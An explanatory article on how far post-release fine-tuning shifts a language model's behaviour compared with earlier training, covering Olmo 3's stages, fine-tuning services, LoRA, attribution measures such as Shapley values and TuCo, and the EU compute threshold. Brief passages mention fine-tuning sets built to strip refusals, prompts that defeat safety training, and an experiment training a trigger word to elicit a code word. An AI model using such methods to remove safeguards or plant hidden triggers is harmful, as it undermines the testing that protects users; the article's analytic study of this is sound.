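# How much fine-tuning after release changes a model's behaviour, compared with training before release

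## The stages of training and where release falls

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The first and by far the largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Shorter stages then turn it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. The developer then releases the model, but training can continue. The developer may train it further, a customer may adapt it through a paid service, and anyone with suitable hardware may alter the weights if they are public. All such training is post-release fine-tuning, and a model that someone makes this way and then publishes or uses separately is a derivative.

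Testing is the main reason it matters how much of a model's behaviour training before release settles and how much fine-tuning can still change afterwards. When a developer or an outside evaluator checks a model for dangerous skills or bad conduct before release, the results describe one particular set of weights. If later fine-tuning only adjusts tone and format, those results remain a fair guide to the derivatives. But if it can remove refusals or shift the model's character, some users will use versions that the results don't describe.

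### One model, stage by stage

Few developers publish a full training recipe. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did so for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, along with the data, the code and saved copies of the weights from every stage. Ai2's newer open suite, described in *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026), has only base models, so Olmo 3 is still the better example of a full recipe. The account below of the 32-billion-weight model follows *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

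Pre-training used 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, code repositories and similar sources. At every position, the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. The model does most of its learning about language and the world at this stage.

Mid-training used 100 billion tokens of selected material, consisting of the best pre-training data, mathematics and code problems, general-knowledge questions and examples of instruction following. Ai2 ran this stage twice in parallel and averaged the resulting weights. Each run was less than 2% as long as pre-training, yet the model's combined mathematics score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 and its code score from 29.8 to 39.7. Ai2's previous 32-billion-parameter model improved similarly in mathematics at the same stage, from 33.2 to 53.9. A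 small amount of well-chosen data late in training can therefore improve a skill greatly, even before anyone starts to turn the model into an assistant.

Ai2 then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, to increase the amount of text it can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. This undid part of the previous step's gain in mathematics, and the score fell back to 61.4. The resulting model is the base model.

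Post-training has three parts in this recipe:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. The method is still next-token prediction, only on different text. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, the answers contain long worked reasoning that other models had written.
- Preference optimisation, here by the common method DPO, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other one.
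- In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each, for instance according to whether a mathematical result is right or a program passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ai2 also included general chat, where no program can check the answer so simply.

The base model took about 47 days to train on a cluster of up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, and post-training took about 9 days. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the total cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per processor-hour. The nine days somewhat overstate the training that went into the final weights, because Ai2 ran SFT and DPO several times with different settings and kept the best result, and because testing took up a good part of the time. Processor time measures the effort spent on each stage, but it is harder to determine how much of the model's behaviour each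 stage accounts for.

Ai2 did not stop at release. It put out Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 and, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, followed it with Olmo 3.1 on 12 December. In between, it had let the same RL run continue for 21 more days on 224 processors, from 750 training steps to 2,300. That comes to roughly a ninth of the processor time behind the base model. The scores, from Ettinger and colleagues, make it possible to follow one model across the line of release:

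| Test | After SFT | After DPO | At release | After 21 more days of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge across subjects) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
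| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Broad knowledge scores hardly changed from one column to the next. Instruction following and safety scores changed a great deal, and both changed more in the three weeks after release than during DPO and the earlier RL combined. The chat score rose by more than nine points with DPO, then lost the entire gain. Anyone still relying on November's safety score in mid-December would have greatly underestimated the model's safety.

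The example is limited because the extra training repeated the developer's own data with the developer's own aims, which is about the most benign kind of post-release change. Scores were also still rising when Ai2 ran out of computing time and stopped the training. The base model can't be added to the table because Ai2 tested base models with a different set of tests and settings. The base model's MMLU score was 76.2, nine points below the score after SFT, but some of the gain may come from the later model reasoning at length before it answers rather than from new knowledge.

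### Who can change a released model

Ai2 gave its retrained model a new number. Other developers may change the model without changing the product name. OpenAI, for example, lists two dated versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, under that name. Customers can request a specific dated version, but people using a chat product usually don't know which version they are using.

Customers can also train a model through a fine-tuning service. The developer or a cloud company keeps the weights on its own machines, the customer uploads examples, and the service trains a private version. These services have changed a lot in 2026, in different directions.

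OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it have been unable to create fine-tuning jobs since 7 May 2026, and those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model have been unable to since 2 July. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to create new jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027.

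The main way to fine-tune Anthropic's Claude after release was through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service. In AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Amazon called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed only one Claude model, the small Claude 3 Haiku, and only for one region in the western United States. But Claude 3 Haiku had had "Legacy" status in that region since 10 March, and Legacy models take no new fine-tuning jobs, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Amazon withdrew the model there on 10 September. By the end of that month, all of Meta's Llama models on the same list had also become Legacy or gone out of service, which left mostly Amazon's own models.

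Google, by contrast, has expanded its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record a public preview of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 22 June 2026, and by early December Google had made it generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The service includes continuous tuning, which lets customers train an already fine-tuned model again.

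Models with open weights present the fewest obstacles to fine-tuning after release, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them without permission. The need to own hardware is also disappearing. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a managed service for models such as Llama 3.1. The American start-up Thinking Machines Lab sells access to a programming interface called Tinker, which its *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes as a way to apply the full range of fine-tuning methods to one's own data with a few lines of code. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the start-up's new model, Inkling 2 Small, fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3.5-4B by itself, writing the tests, preparing the data, comparing training plans and correcting its own mistakes. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes,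 cost $426 and cut the small model's prediction error on unseen data by about 15%.

Some companies go much further. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters takes an open-weight model, continues its pre-training on the company's own data and then puts it through several stages of post-training. Changes after release can therefore range from an afternoon's work on a few hundred examples to repeating most of the developer's training stages. If closed services keep narrowing their fine-tuning options, more of this work will happen on open weights, where the original developer sees neither the data nor the result and cannot set a shutdown date.

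### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. This takes a lot of memory and leaves the customer with a complete second copy to store and run. The usual way to reduce these demands is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues (2021) introduced. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

A network consists largely of matrices, which are tables of weights. Let W₀ be one of them, with n_out rows and n_in columns; given an input a, it produces the output W₀a. LoRA adds a second term:

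h = W₀a + BAa

Here A has r rows and n_in columns, B has n_out rows and r columns, and r is a small number that the user picks. Only A and B change during training. Together they have r × (n_in + n_out) weights, while the full matrix has n_in × n_out. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses r = 8 and mentions 4,096 as a typical matrix width. With those values, a square matrix has 16,777,216 weights and LoRA adds 65,536, which is 1/256 as many. Hu and colleagues report that on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA can reduce the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

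Whatever the input, BAa can also change the matrix's output in at most r independent directions. Even so, LoRA's effects on behaviour need not be small. Hu and colleagues found that it did as well as full fine-tuning, or better, on the tasks they tried. It can also affect abilities outside the target task. Before Thomson Reuters turned to heavier training, it used fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, and by Lorica's account the models improved on the target tasks while other abilities got worse. That is one company's experience, but it is a reason not to judge the size of a behavioural change by the number of weights trained.

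Although W₀ itself stays fixed, the network computes with the sum W₀ + BA, so LoRA counts as a change to the weights.

### Changes that involve no training

A product's behaviour can also change without further training. The operator may rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A service that runs several models may route a request to a different one. The operator may compress the model to save memory, which slightly rounds the stored weights. A fault in the serving software may also spoil a good model's answers.

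Much of what customers think of as customisation is probably prompting. Google Cloud advises its users to start with prompting and fine-tune only if they still need to, ideally with at least 100 labelled examples. A new prompt and a new round of training can look the same to outsiders, so complaints that a commercial model has changed are hard to interpret.

### Two comparisons

Researchers can measure the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with the released model that the developer made from it. To measure the effect of post-release fine-tuning directly, they can compare a released model with its fine-tuned version.

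Comparisons of base and released models are far more common, partly because developers of open models often publish both, so researchers can simply download and test them. Ettinger and colleagues point out an exception, Qwen 3 32B, which has no public base model. Many papers also use "fine-tuning" for all training after pre-training, whether it happens before or after release.

This work is relevant to fine-tuning after release because a customer's fine-tuning job uses the same methods on the same kind of network, usually with far less data. If a developer's whole post-training doesn't change where a piece of knowledge is stored, a few hundred customer examples on another subject probably won't either.

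But the evidence is indirect, partly because the stages overlap. Ai2 included instruction data and reasoning examples in mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. Its base model is therefore already partly an assistant, and comparing it with the released model will understate how much training it takes to make one. Post-training by a developer also has a different purpose from fine-tuning by a customer. A developer tests its model on a wide range of tasks and tries not to lose ground on any of them, whereas a customer may care about only one task and never check the others.

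Fine-tuning before release and fine-tuning after it differ most in the model they start from. A base model has had no dedicated training in when to refuse, so it has little refusal behaviour to lose. A released model has much more, which the developer added late in training and with comparatively little data. Comparing base and released models can show what it took to add this behaviour, but only experiments on released models can show how easily further fine-tuning removes it.

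## What it means to give a training stage a share of behaviour

For a single model, a figure such as "70% of its behaviour comes from pre-training" has no meaning. A rectangle three metres long and two metres wide has an area of six square metres, but nobody can say how many of the six come from the length, because a rectangle needs both length and width to have any area. Much the same is true of a language model, because a few thousand example conversations would teach it almost nothing if it had not been pre-trained, and it would not be an assistant without them.

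If a second rectangle is longer and wider than the first, however, it makes sense to ask how much of the extra area comes from the extra length and how much from the extra width. One corner of that extra area exists only because both sides grew, and someone has to decide where to count it. Similarly, anyone who gives a training stage a share of behaviour has to state which versions of the model they are comparing, which behaviour they are measuring, and how they count any change that depends on both stages together.

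### Four measures

The most general measure compares everything that two versions might write. For a prompt x, a model gives each possible answer y some probability. If P is the later version and Q the earlier one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y|x) · log [P(y|x) / Q(y|x)]

KL divergence measures how much more probable the later model makes its own answers than the earlier model does, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over those answers. It is zero only if the two versions behave identically on the prompt, and it has no upper limit. There are too many possible answers to add up, so researchers sample some from the later model and average the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. KL divergence counts every change, whether or not anyone cares about it. Learning to open each answer with "Certainly!" therefore produces a large divergence,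 while starting to help with one dangerous request in a thousand hardly changes the average.

Most experiments report something simpler, the change in a behavioural rate:

Δ = r(after) − r(before)

Here r is the proportion of test prompts on which the model does some particular thing, such as refusing. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure behaviour outside the test. Dividing the base model's r by the released model's r is also a bad way to calculate how much of the behaviour pre-training supplied. Suppose a base model refuses 10% of harmful requests and the released model refuses 60%. By that calculation, pre-training supplied a sixth of the refusals. But if every answer is either a refusal or compliance, then compliance fell from 90% to 40%, and by the same calculation pre-training supplied more than twice the released model's compliance.

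A third measure needs at least four models. In a factorial experiment, researchers combine every pre-training corpus with every fine-tuning set. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a two-by-two design of this sort, which they call cross-tuning. The rate for corpus i and fine-tuning set j then splits into four parts:

r_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + c_ij

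The overall mean is μ, a_i is the average effect of corpus i, b_j is the average effect of fine-tuning set j, and c_ij is the interaction, which is whatever remains. The corpus's share of the variance is the sum of a_i² over all the models, divided by the sum of (r_ij − μ)² over the same models. The other two shares use b_j and c_ij in place of a_i.

The fourth measure is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It starts from one model and moves to another by swapping the causes one at a time, notes how much each swap adds, and averages over all the orders in which the swaps could happen. For n causes, the credit of cause i is

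φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other causes and v(S) is the rate once the causes in S have been swapped. The credits always add up to the full difference between the two models.

All four measures are based on what a model writes. The Tuning Contribution, from *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025), instead compares the sizes of two parts of a model's internal computation on one prompt.

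### An invented example

In this invented example, a laboratory pre-trains one model on corpus A and another on corpus B, then fine-tunes one copy of each model on set X and another on set Y. It measures how often each of the four fine-tuned models refuses requests from a fixed list.

| | Fine-tuning set X | Fine-tuning set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 10% | 30% |
| Corpus B | 20% | 60% |

The mean rate across the four models is 30%. Models trained on corpus A average 20% and those trained on corpus B average 40%, so the corpus effect is 10 points above or below the mean. Models with fine-tuning X average 15% and those with Y average 45%, so the fine-tuning effect is 15 points above or below the mean. Subtracting both effects from the mean predicts 5% for AX, but its actual rate is 10%. The other three models also differ from their predictions by 5 points, and this difference is the interaction.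 Squaring each effect and summing over the four models gives 400 for the corpus, 900 for fine-tuning and 100 for the interaction. Of the 1,400 total, the corpus accounts for 28.6%, fine-tuning for 64.3% and the interaction for 7.1%.

Going from AX to BY raises the rate by 50 points. If the corpus changes first, the rate rises from 10% to 20%, and then to 60% with the new fine-tuning set, so the corpus gets 10 points of credit and fine-tuning gets 40. If the fine-tuning set changes first, the rate rises from 10% to 30% and then to 60%, so fine-tuning gets 20 points and the corpus gets 30. The Shapley split averages the two orders, giving 20 points to the corpus and 30 to fine-tuning. These are orders in which we compare the models, all four of which were pre-trained before they were fine-tuned.

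From the same four numbers, the Shapley method gives the corpus a 40% share and the variance method gives it 28.6%. The variance method squares the effects, which favours the larger one, and reports the interaction separately. The Shapley method splits the interaction equally between the two factors. KL divergence gives no shares, because the divergences of the separate steps don't add up to the total. If refusing and complying are the only two answers, the divergence of BY from AX is 0.75, but the two steps through BX add up to only 0.43 and those through AY to 0.35. KL divergence also depends on direction, and the divergence of AX from BY is 0.55.

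Now suppose Y were a milder set that produced 15% refusals with corpus A and 30% with corpus B. Both corpora and the results for X stay the same.

| Method | Corpus | Fine-tuning | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, original Y | 28.6% | 64.3% | 7.1% |
| Variance, milder Y | 71.4% | 25.7% | 2.9% |
| Shapley, original Y | 40% | 60% | split evenly |
| Shapley, milder Y | 62.5% | 37.5% | split evenly |

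The laboratory's result shows only that its two corpora differ more than its two fine-tuning sets do, even if the laboratory announces that refusal is 70% pre-training. Real experiments have the same limitation. A study that compares two ordinary instruction datasets will tend to find that fine-tuning matters little, while one that includes a dataset built to remove refusals will find that it matters a lot, and both can be right.

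Percentages can also become meaningless when the two stages have opposite effects. The refusal rate falls by 10 points from AY to BX. The Shapley credits are +20 points for the corpus and −30 for fine-tuning, so their shares of the change would be −200% and 300%.

It is usually better to look at the decision at hand than to average. For a customer who already has the model trained on corpus B, the choice between X and Y makes a difference of 40 points. The Shapley figure of 30 is an average that matches no customer's situation. The same arithmetic applies after release, with two released models in place of the corpora and two customers' datasets in place of X and Y.

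### The noise floor

Two models can differ in measured behaviour even if the stage under study had no effect, partly because of sampling error. A rate p measured on n independent prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so a refusal rate of 30% on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Estimates of interactions are less certain because they combine four rates. In the example, Y adds 20 points more with corpus B than with corpus A. With 100 prompts per model and independent errors, that difference has a standard error of 8.4 points.

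More prompts reduce this error, but they do nothing about the random seed, the number that fixes such things as the order of the training examples. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, fine-tuned a small released model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning until it answered the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Three runs with identical settings and different seeds produced the code word on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. Twenty prompts is few, but sampling error alone can't plausibly explain a gap between 40% and 100%. The standard deviation across the three runs is 30 points. If refusal rates varied that much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 42 points, and the 50-point step from AX to BY would hardly stand out. (Three runs give only a crude estimate, and reinforcement learning on a very small model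 may well be noisier than most fine-tuning.)

Itzhak and colleagues measured seed noise on the other side of release. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times each on unchanged instruction data and took the standard deviation of the scores on 32 cognitive biases:

σ_B = Std( B(M′₁), …, B(M′_K) )

where B(M′_k) is the bias score of the k-th run. On average the bias scores varied slightly more than scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. A noise floor for knowledge therefore can't stand in for one on behaviour. Averaged over the seeds, the bias scores correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues take this as a sign that the original patterns largely survive, which seems a little generous. It's also hard to tell how much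 of the gap is seed noise, since the new runs used LoRA and, for T5, only 350,000 of the 15 million original examples.

The wording of the prompts also matters. One bias in this literature is the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. If rewording the same facts can change a model's answer, a test that words each question only one way partly measures the effect of the wording. The benchmark used for 30 of the 32 biases has 200 scenarios per bias, with five variations of each scenario.

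A factorial experiment with one run per combination can't separate interaction from noise, because c_ij includes both. The 7.1% in the invented example might be due entirely to differences between random seeds. Finding out would require repeated runs of each combination, which multiplies the amount of training needed.

### Shares of input and the one-third rule

A training stage's share of the input is far easier to calculate than its share of behaviour. Pre-training supplied about 96% of the tokens used to train Olmo 3's base model, but some of the largest gains in Olmo 3's mathematics and safety scores came in the far smaller stages that followed.

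European regulators use a share of training computation to decide when fine-tuning makes a new provider. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, but it doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, says this happens only when the modified model differs significantly from the original in how general it is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

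Anything the original provider does to its own model, before or after release, counts as part of that model's lifecycle. So Ai2's extra training of Olmo 3 would not have created a new model in this sense, however long it lasted. If another company had done the same training, the amount would have been well under the threshold.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them and expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

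A compute threshold has some merit because a company can work out before training whether it will exceed it, and nobody has to agree on a list of behaviours or measure a noise floor. The Commission also sensibly made the threshold relative, because training on a given amount of data takes more computation in a larger model. The same modification could therefore fall above or below a fixed threshold depending on the model's size.

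Compute is a poor measure of behavioural change, though. It depends on how much data a model is trained on and hardly at all on what the data contain. X, Y and the milder Y could all be the same length and take the same compute to train on. A long run on text that the model already predicts well might use a lot of compute but change little. The European Commission argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk. Even if that is so, it doesn't follow that the provider can foresee the effect of every modification below the threshold, and the Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach it.

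Nautiyal's experiments show that a small amount of training can have a large effect. Before the 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model had a warm-up of 200 steps on just ten examples that paired the nonsense word with the code word. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, Nautiyal removed the rewarded answers that reinforced the habit and trained again. With one seed, the rate fell by 35 points to about 65%, and the ten examples account for what remained. But a model that never writes "QZXBT" never earns the reward for it, so without those examples the reinforcement learning would probably have taught nothing. Removing the warm-up would then lower the rate by nearly 100 points, while removing the rewarded answers lowered it by 35. Together these drops exceed the original rate, so they can't be shares of it.

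### Tracing an answer back through the stages

Instead of comparing whole models, researchers can try to follow one model's training history. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the credit of a stage S as the change in behaviour that would result from skipping its updates:

τ_S = γ(x, θ_K) − γ(x, θ_K(0_S))

Here γ is some measure of behaviour on input x, θ_K is the final set of weights, and θ_K(0_S) is the set that training would have produced without stage S. The definition is clear, but the credits it gives to different stages need not add up to the total difference. In the invented example, replacing Y with X in model BY removes 40 points and replacing B with A removes 30, which makes 70, although the total difference is 50.

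Retraining a model without one of its stages is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the result. They treat each update as a small nudge to the weights, calculate how later updates would have carried that nudge forward, and add up the nudges of a stage. Scores calculated this way do add up across stages, but only because the approximation leaves the interactions out. Their bound on the error is

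|τ_S − τ̂_S| ≤ ½ L D² · e^(2ηΛ(K − t₀))

where D is the combined size of the stage's updates, K − t₀ is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, η is the learning rate, and L and Λ describe how curved and how unstable the process is. Pre-training has by far the most steps and it comes first, so the bound is loosest for the very stage that people most want to credit.

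Zhang and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining smaller networks with a stage left out. When networks were trained on photographs of faces in three stages, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.55 for the first stage, 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third, in line with the bound. On chest X-rays, however, the correlation was lowest for the last stage. For a Gemma-3 language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.98. The method needs a record of the whole training run, which few developers publish, and it is not yet known whether it can work on large models.

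A finer-grained approach looks for individual training examples. An influence function estimates how an output would change if one example had been missing from the training data. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, extended the idea so that it could trace a fine-tuned model's prediction back to pre-training data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, adapted it to language models in which fine-tuning changes all the weights. For a pre-training example z and a test question x, their formula is

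I(z, x) = ∇m(x, θ_ft)ᵀ · (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ · H_pt⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_pt(z, θ_pt)

The formula works from right to left. The last factor is the gradient of the pre-training error on z, the direction in which the example pushes the weights. H_pt describes the curvature of the error around the pre-trained weights, and its inverse turns that push into an estimated shift in the finished base model. The next factor estimates how much of the shift remains after fine-tuning, and the first converts that remainder into a change in m, the chosen measure of the answer.

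The derivation assumes that fine-tuning leaves the weights close to their original values, with α setting how strongly they are pulled towards those values. Bao and colleagues found that, in two pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the weights had moved by no more than 8% of their original overall size. This supports the assumption, but a small change in weights can still cause a large change in behaviour.

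The researchers tested whether the method could find the sentences that supported known facts, using a model with 560 million weights. With suitable settings, it did better than an influence function that ignores the separate stages, but they acknowledge that its retrieval was far from perfect. They also tried it on dolly-v2-3b, which has about three billion weights. The model answered "China" when asked where fortune cookies originated. The Wikipedia article that the method ranked as most influential says that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and describes a similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. The article is relevant but contradicts the answer, so high influence doesn't mean that a document supports what the model wrote.

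Bao and colleagues' method is also less suited to studying behaviour than facts. To avoid going through the whole corpus, they first select documents whose meaning resembles the question. This works for a factual question about fortune cookies, but a habit such as refusing or flattering may come from millions of documents on unrelated subjects, and the first filter would discard most of them.

Even when the cause of a behaviour is known, an attribution method can appear to work without having identified that cause. Nautiyal tested several gradient-based methods on the code-word runs, where the answers that had earned the extra reward were on record. The methods picked out these answers at more than four times the rate of chance. But so did a control that ranked training steps by the size of their gradients and had no information about the code word, and it matched or beat the best real method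 on two of the three seeds. The methods had mostly found the steps at which the model was learning anything at all. The gradients of the code word's own tokens did give a signal that held on all three seeds, provided that the comparison used places where the model had actually written the word. This approach is harder to apply to a refusal or a change of tone, because neither is tied to a single word.

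## Comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning

Comparing two finished versions of a model requires only their weights, whereas tracing an answer back through training requires a record of the whole training run. The comparison may also reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. But it can replace behavioural tests only if the size of the internal changes indicates the size of the behavioural ones, and several experiments make that doubtful.

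### TuCo step by step

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token of the prompt, it holds a list of usually thousands of numbers, called the hidden state. Each layer uses the current hidden states to calculate a new list for each token, then adds that list to the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

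To calculate the Tuning Contribution, or TuCo, Nuti and colleagues run the fine-tuned model on a prompt. At each layer l they also run the same layer of the earlier model on the same hidden state x_l, which gives two quantities:

PTC_l = f_earlier(x_l)

FTC_l = f_later(x_l) − f_earlier(x_l)

The pre-training component (PTC) is what the pre-trained model's version of a layer would add to the fine-tuned model's hidden state. The fine-tuning component (FTC) is the rest of what the fine-tuned layer adds. This split holds for any method of fine-tuning. If the two models ran separately, their hidden states would diverge after the first layer, and the difference at layer 20 would combine that layer's change with the effects of all the changes before it.

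TuCo sums both components over all the layers, at the last token only, and compares their sizes:

TuCo = ‖Σ FTC_l‖ / (‖Σ PTC_l‖ + ‖Σ FTC_l‖)

Here ‖·‖ means the sum of the absolute values in a list. In this invented example, the model has two layers and its hidden states have two numbers:

| | Earlier layer would add | Later layer adds | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (0, 1) |
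| Layer 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Sum | (4, 3) | (5, 3) | (1, 0) |

The sizes of the two sums are 7 and 1, so TuCo is 1/8, or 0.125. The remainders for the second number cancel out, so they don't affect the result.

TuCo can be above zero even when fine-tuning leaves the model's output unchanged, so a value of 0.125 doesn't mean that fine-tuning caused an eighth of the answer. An even simpler model shows this. Let the hidden state be a single number that starts at 0. The earlier model's first layer adds 1, and its second layer adds whatever number it receives, so the model ends at 2. In a case adapted from Nuti and colleagues, the fine-tuned first layer adds 2 and the second adds nothing. The model still ends at 2, but the remainders are 1 and −2, the pre-training components are 1 and 2, and TuCo is 1/4.

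TuCo can also be zero when fine-tuning has changed the output. Suppose the fine-tuned first layer adds 2 and the second adds 1, so the model ends at 3 instead of 2. The earlier second layer would have added 2 at that point, so the remainders are 1 and −1, and TuCo is zero. Fine-tuning made the first step larger, which would also make the earlier model's second step larger, and the formula counts all of that second increase as pre-training. TuCo is a ratio of magnitudes and doesn't measure how much of the output fine-tuning caused.

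The measure also requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and the two versions must have matching layers. Developers can calculate it for their own models, but outsiders can do so only for open models whose base model is also public. It takes roughly two runs per prompt.

### Scaling the fine-tuning component

Nuti and colleagues tested their decomposition on nine open models with up to 13 billion weights, comparing pre-trained models with fine-tuned versions such as Llama 2's chat models. In one experiment, they multiplied the fine-tuning component at every layer by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25, where 1 leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged. They then gave the models 23 sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personality and political and religious views.

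For each set, they looked for the factor that raised agreement most and checked it on questions they had held back. Average agreement rose by 1.55% to 5.18%, depending on the model. With the factor chosen to lower agreement most, agreement fell by 2.80% to 25.24%. Llama 2 13B showed one of the larger effects, agreeing 24% more with Christian beliefs when the factor was 1.25. On MMLU, choosing a factor for each subject gave a statistically significant gain in 71% of the 57 subjects, with average gains of 1.03% to 2.69%.

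So the component does affect what models answer, mostly by modest amounts over this range. But we can't tell from the experiment how different an answer with a TuCo of 0.1, for example, would have been without fine-tuning.

Nuti and colleagues also checked whether TuCo is higher on the kind of text developers use for fine-tuning. They compared chat prompts with web excerpts and calculated the AUC, the probability that a random chat prompt has a higher TuCo than a random web excerpt. Chance would give 0.5. Eight of the nine models scored between 0.89 and 1.0, and the ninth, a version of Gemma 7B called Zephyr, scored 0.63. TuCo also tends to fall on prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

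TuCo and the gap between the base and fine-tuned models' final hidden states can move in opposite directions. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a series of questions, each answered "No", followed by one more harmless question. As they added the first few examples, TuCo rose while the gap shrank.

### TuCo on a released model and its derivative

The formula works for any two versions of a model with matching layers, and at least one team has applied it to fine-tuning after release. In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small released model that answers questions about images, to sort photographs into 20 classes, ten of them common in the training data and ten rare. For food, each common class had 750 photographs and each rare class had five. For aircraft, the numbers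 were 60 and two.

The derivatives became very good at the common classes but often did worse on the rare ones than the released model had. Ben Baruch and colleagues then removed the fine-tuning component from every layer:

| | Food | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| TuCo of the derivatives | 0.052–0.055 | 0.019–0.020 |
| Rare classes labelled correctly | 67.9% | 34.3% |
| Same, without the fine-tuning component | 89.2% | 77.7% |

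A component with a TuCo of about 2% accounted for a loss of 43 percentage points. The aircraft models had less than half the TuCo of the food models but about twice the loss, so TuCo ranked the two cases in the wrong order.

The test made large effects easier to find. The model had to pick one of 20 class names, and most of the rare classes closely resembled a common one (such as filet mignon and steak), so a slight shift in the scores can change the answer from one to the other. Removing the fine-tuning component also doesn't fully recover the released model, because the fine-tuned input and output matrices stay in place. Still, a low TuCo clearly doesn't guarantee that a derivative behaves like the model it came from.

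### Task vectors and interpolation

The simplest comparison is to subtract one set of weights from the other. The result is a task vector, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) uses to build new models without further training:

τ = θ_later − θ_earlier

θ_new = θ_earlier + λτ

Setting λ to 0 gives the earlier model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Intermediate values interpolate between the two, and a negative λ moves the model away from what it learned in fine-tuning. Adding two task vectors to the same model gives a model that can do both tasks. Task vectors can also be combined by analogy. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) writes this as τ_A + (τ_B − τ_C), which gives a vector for a new task that relates to task A as task B relates to task C.

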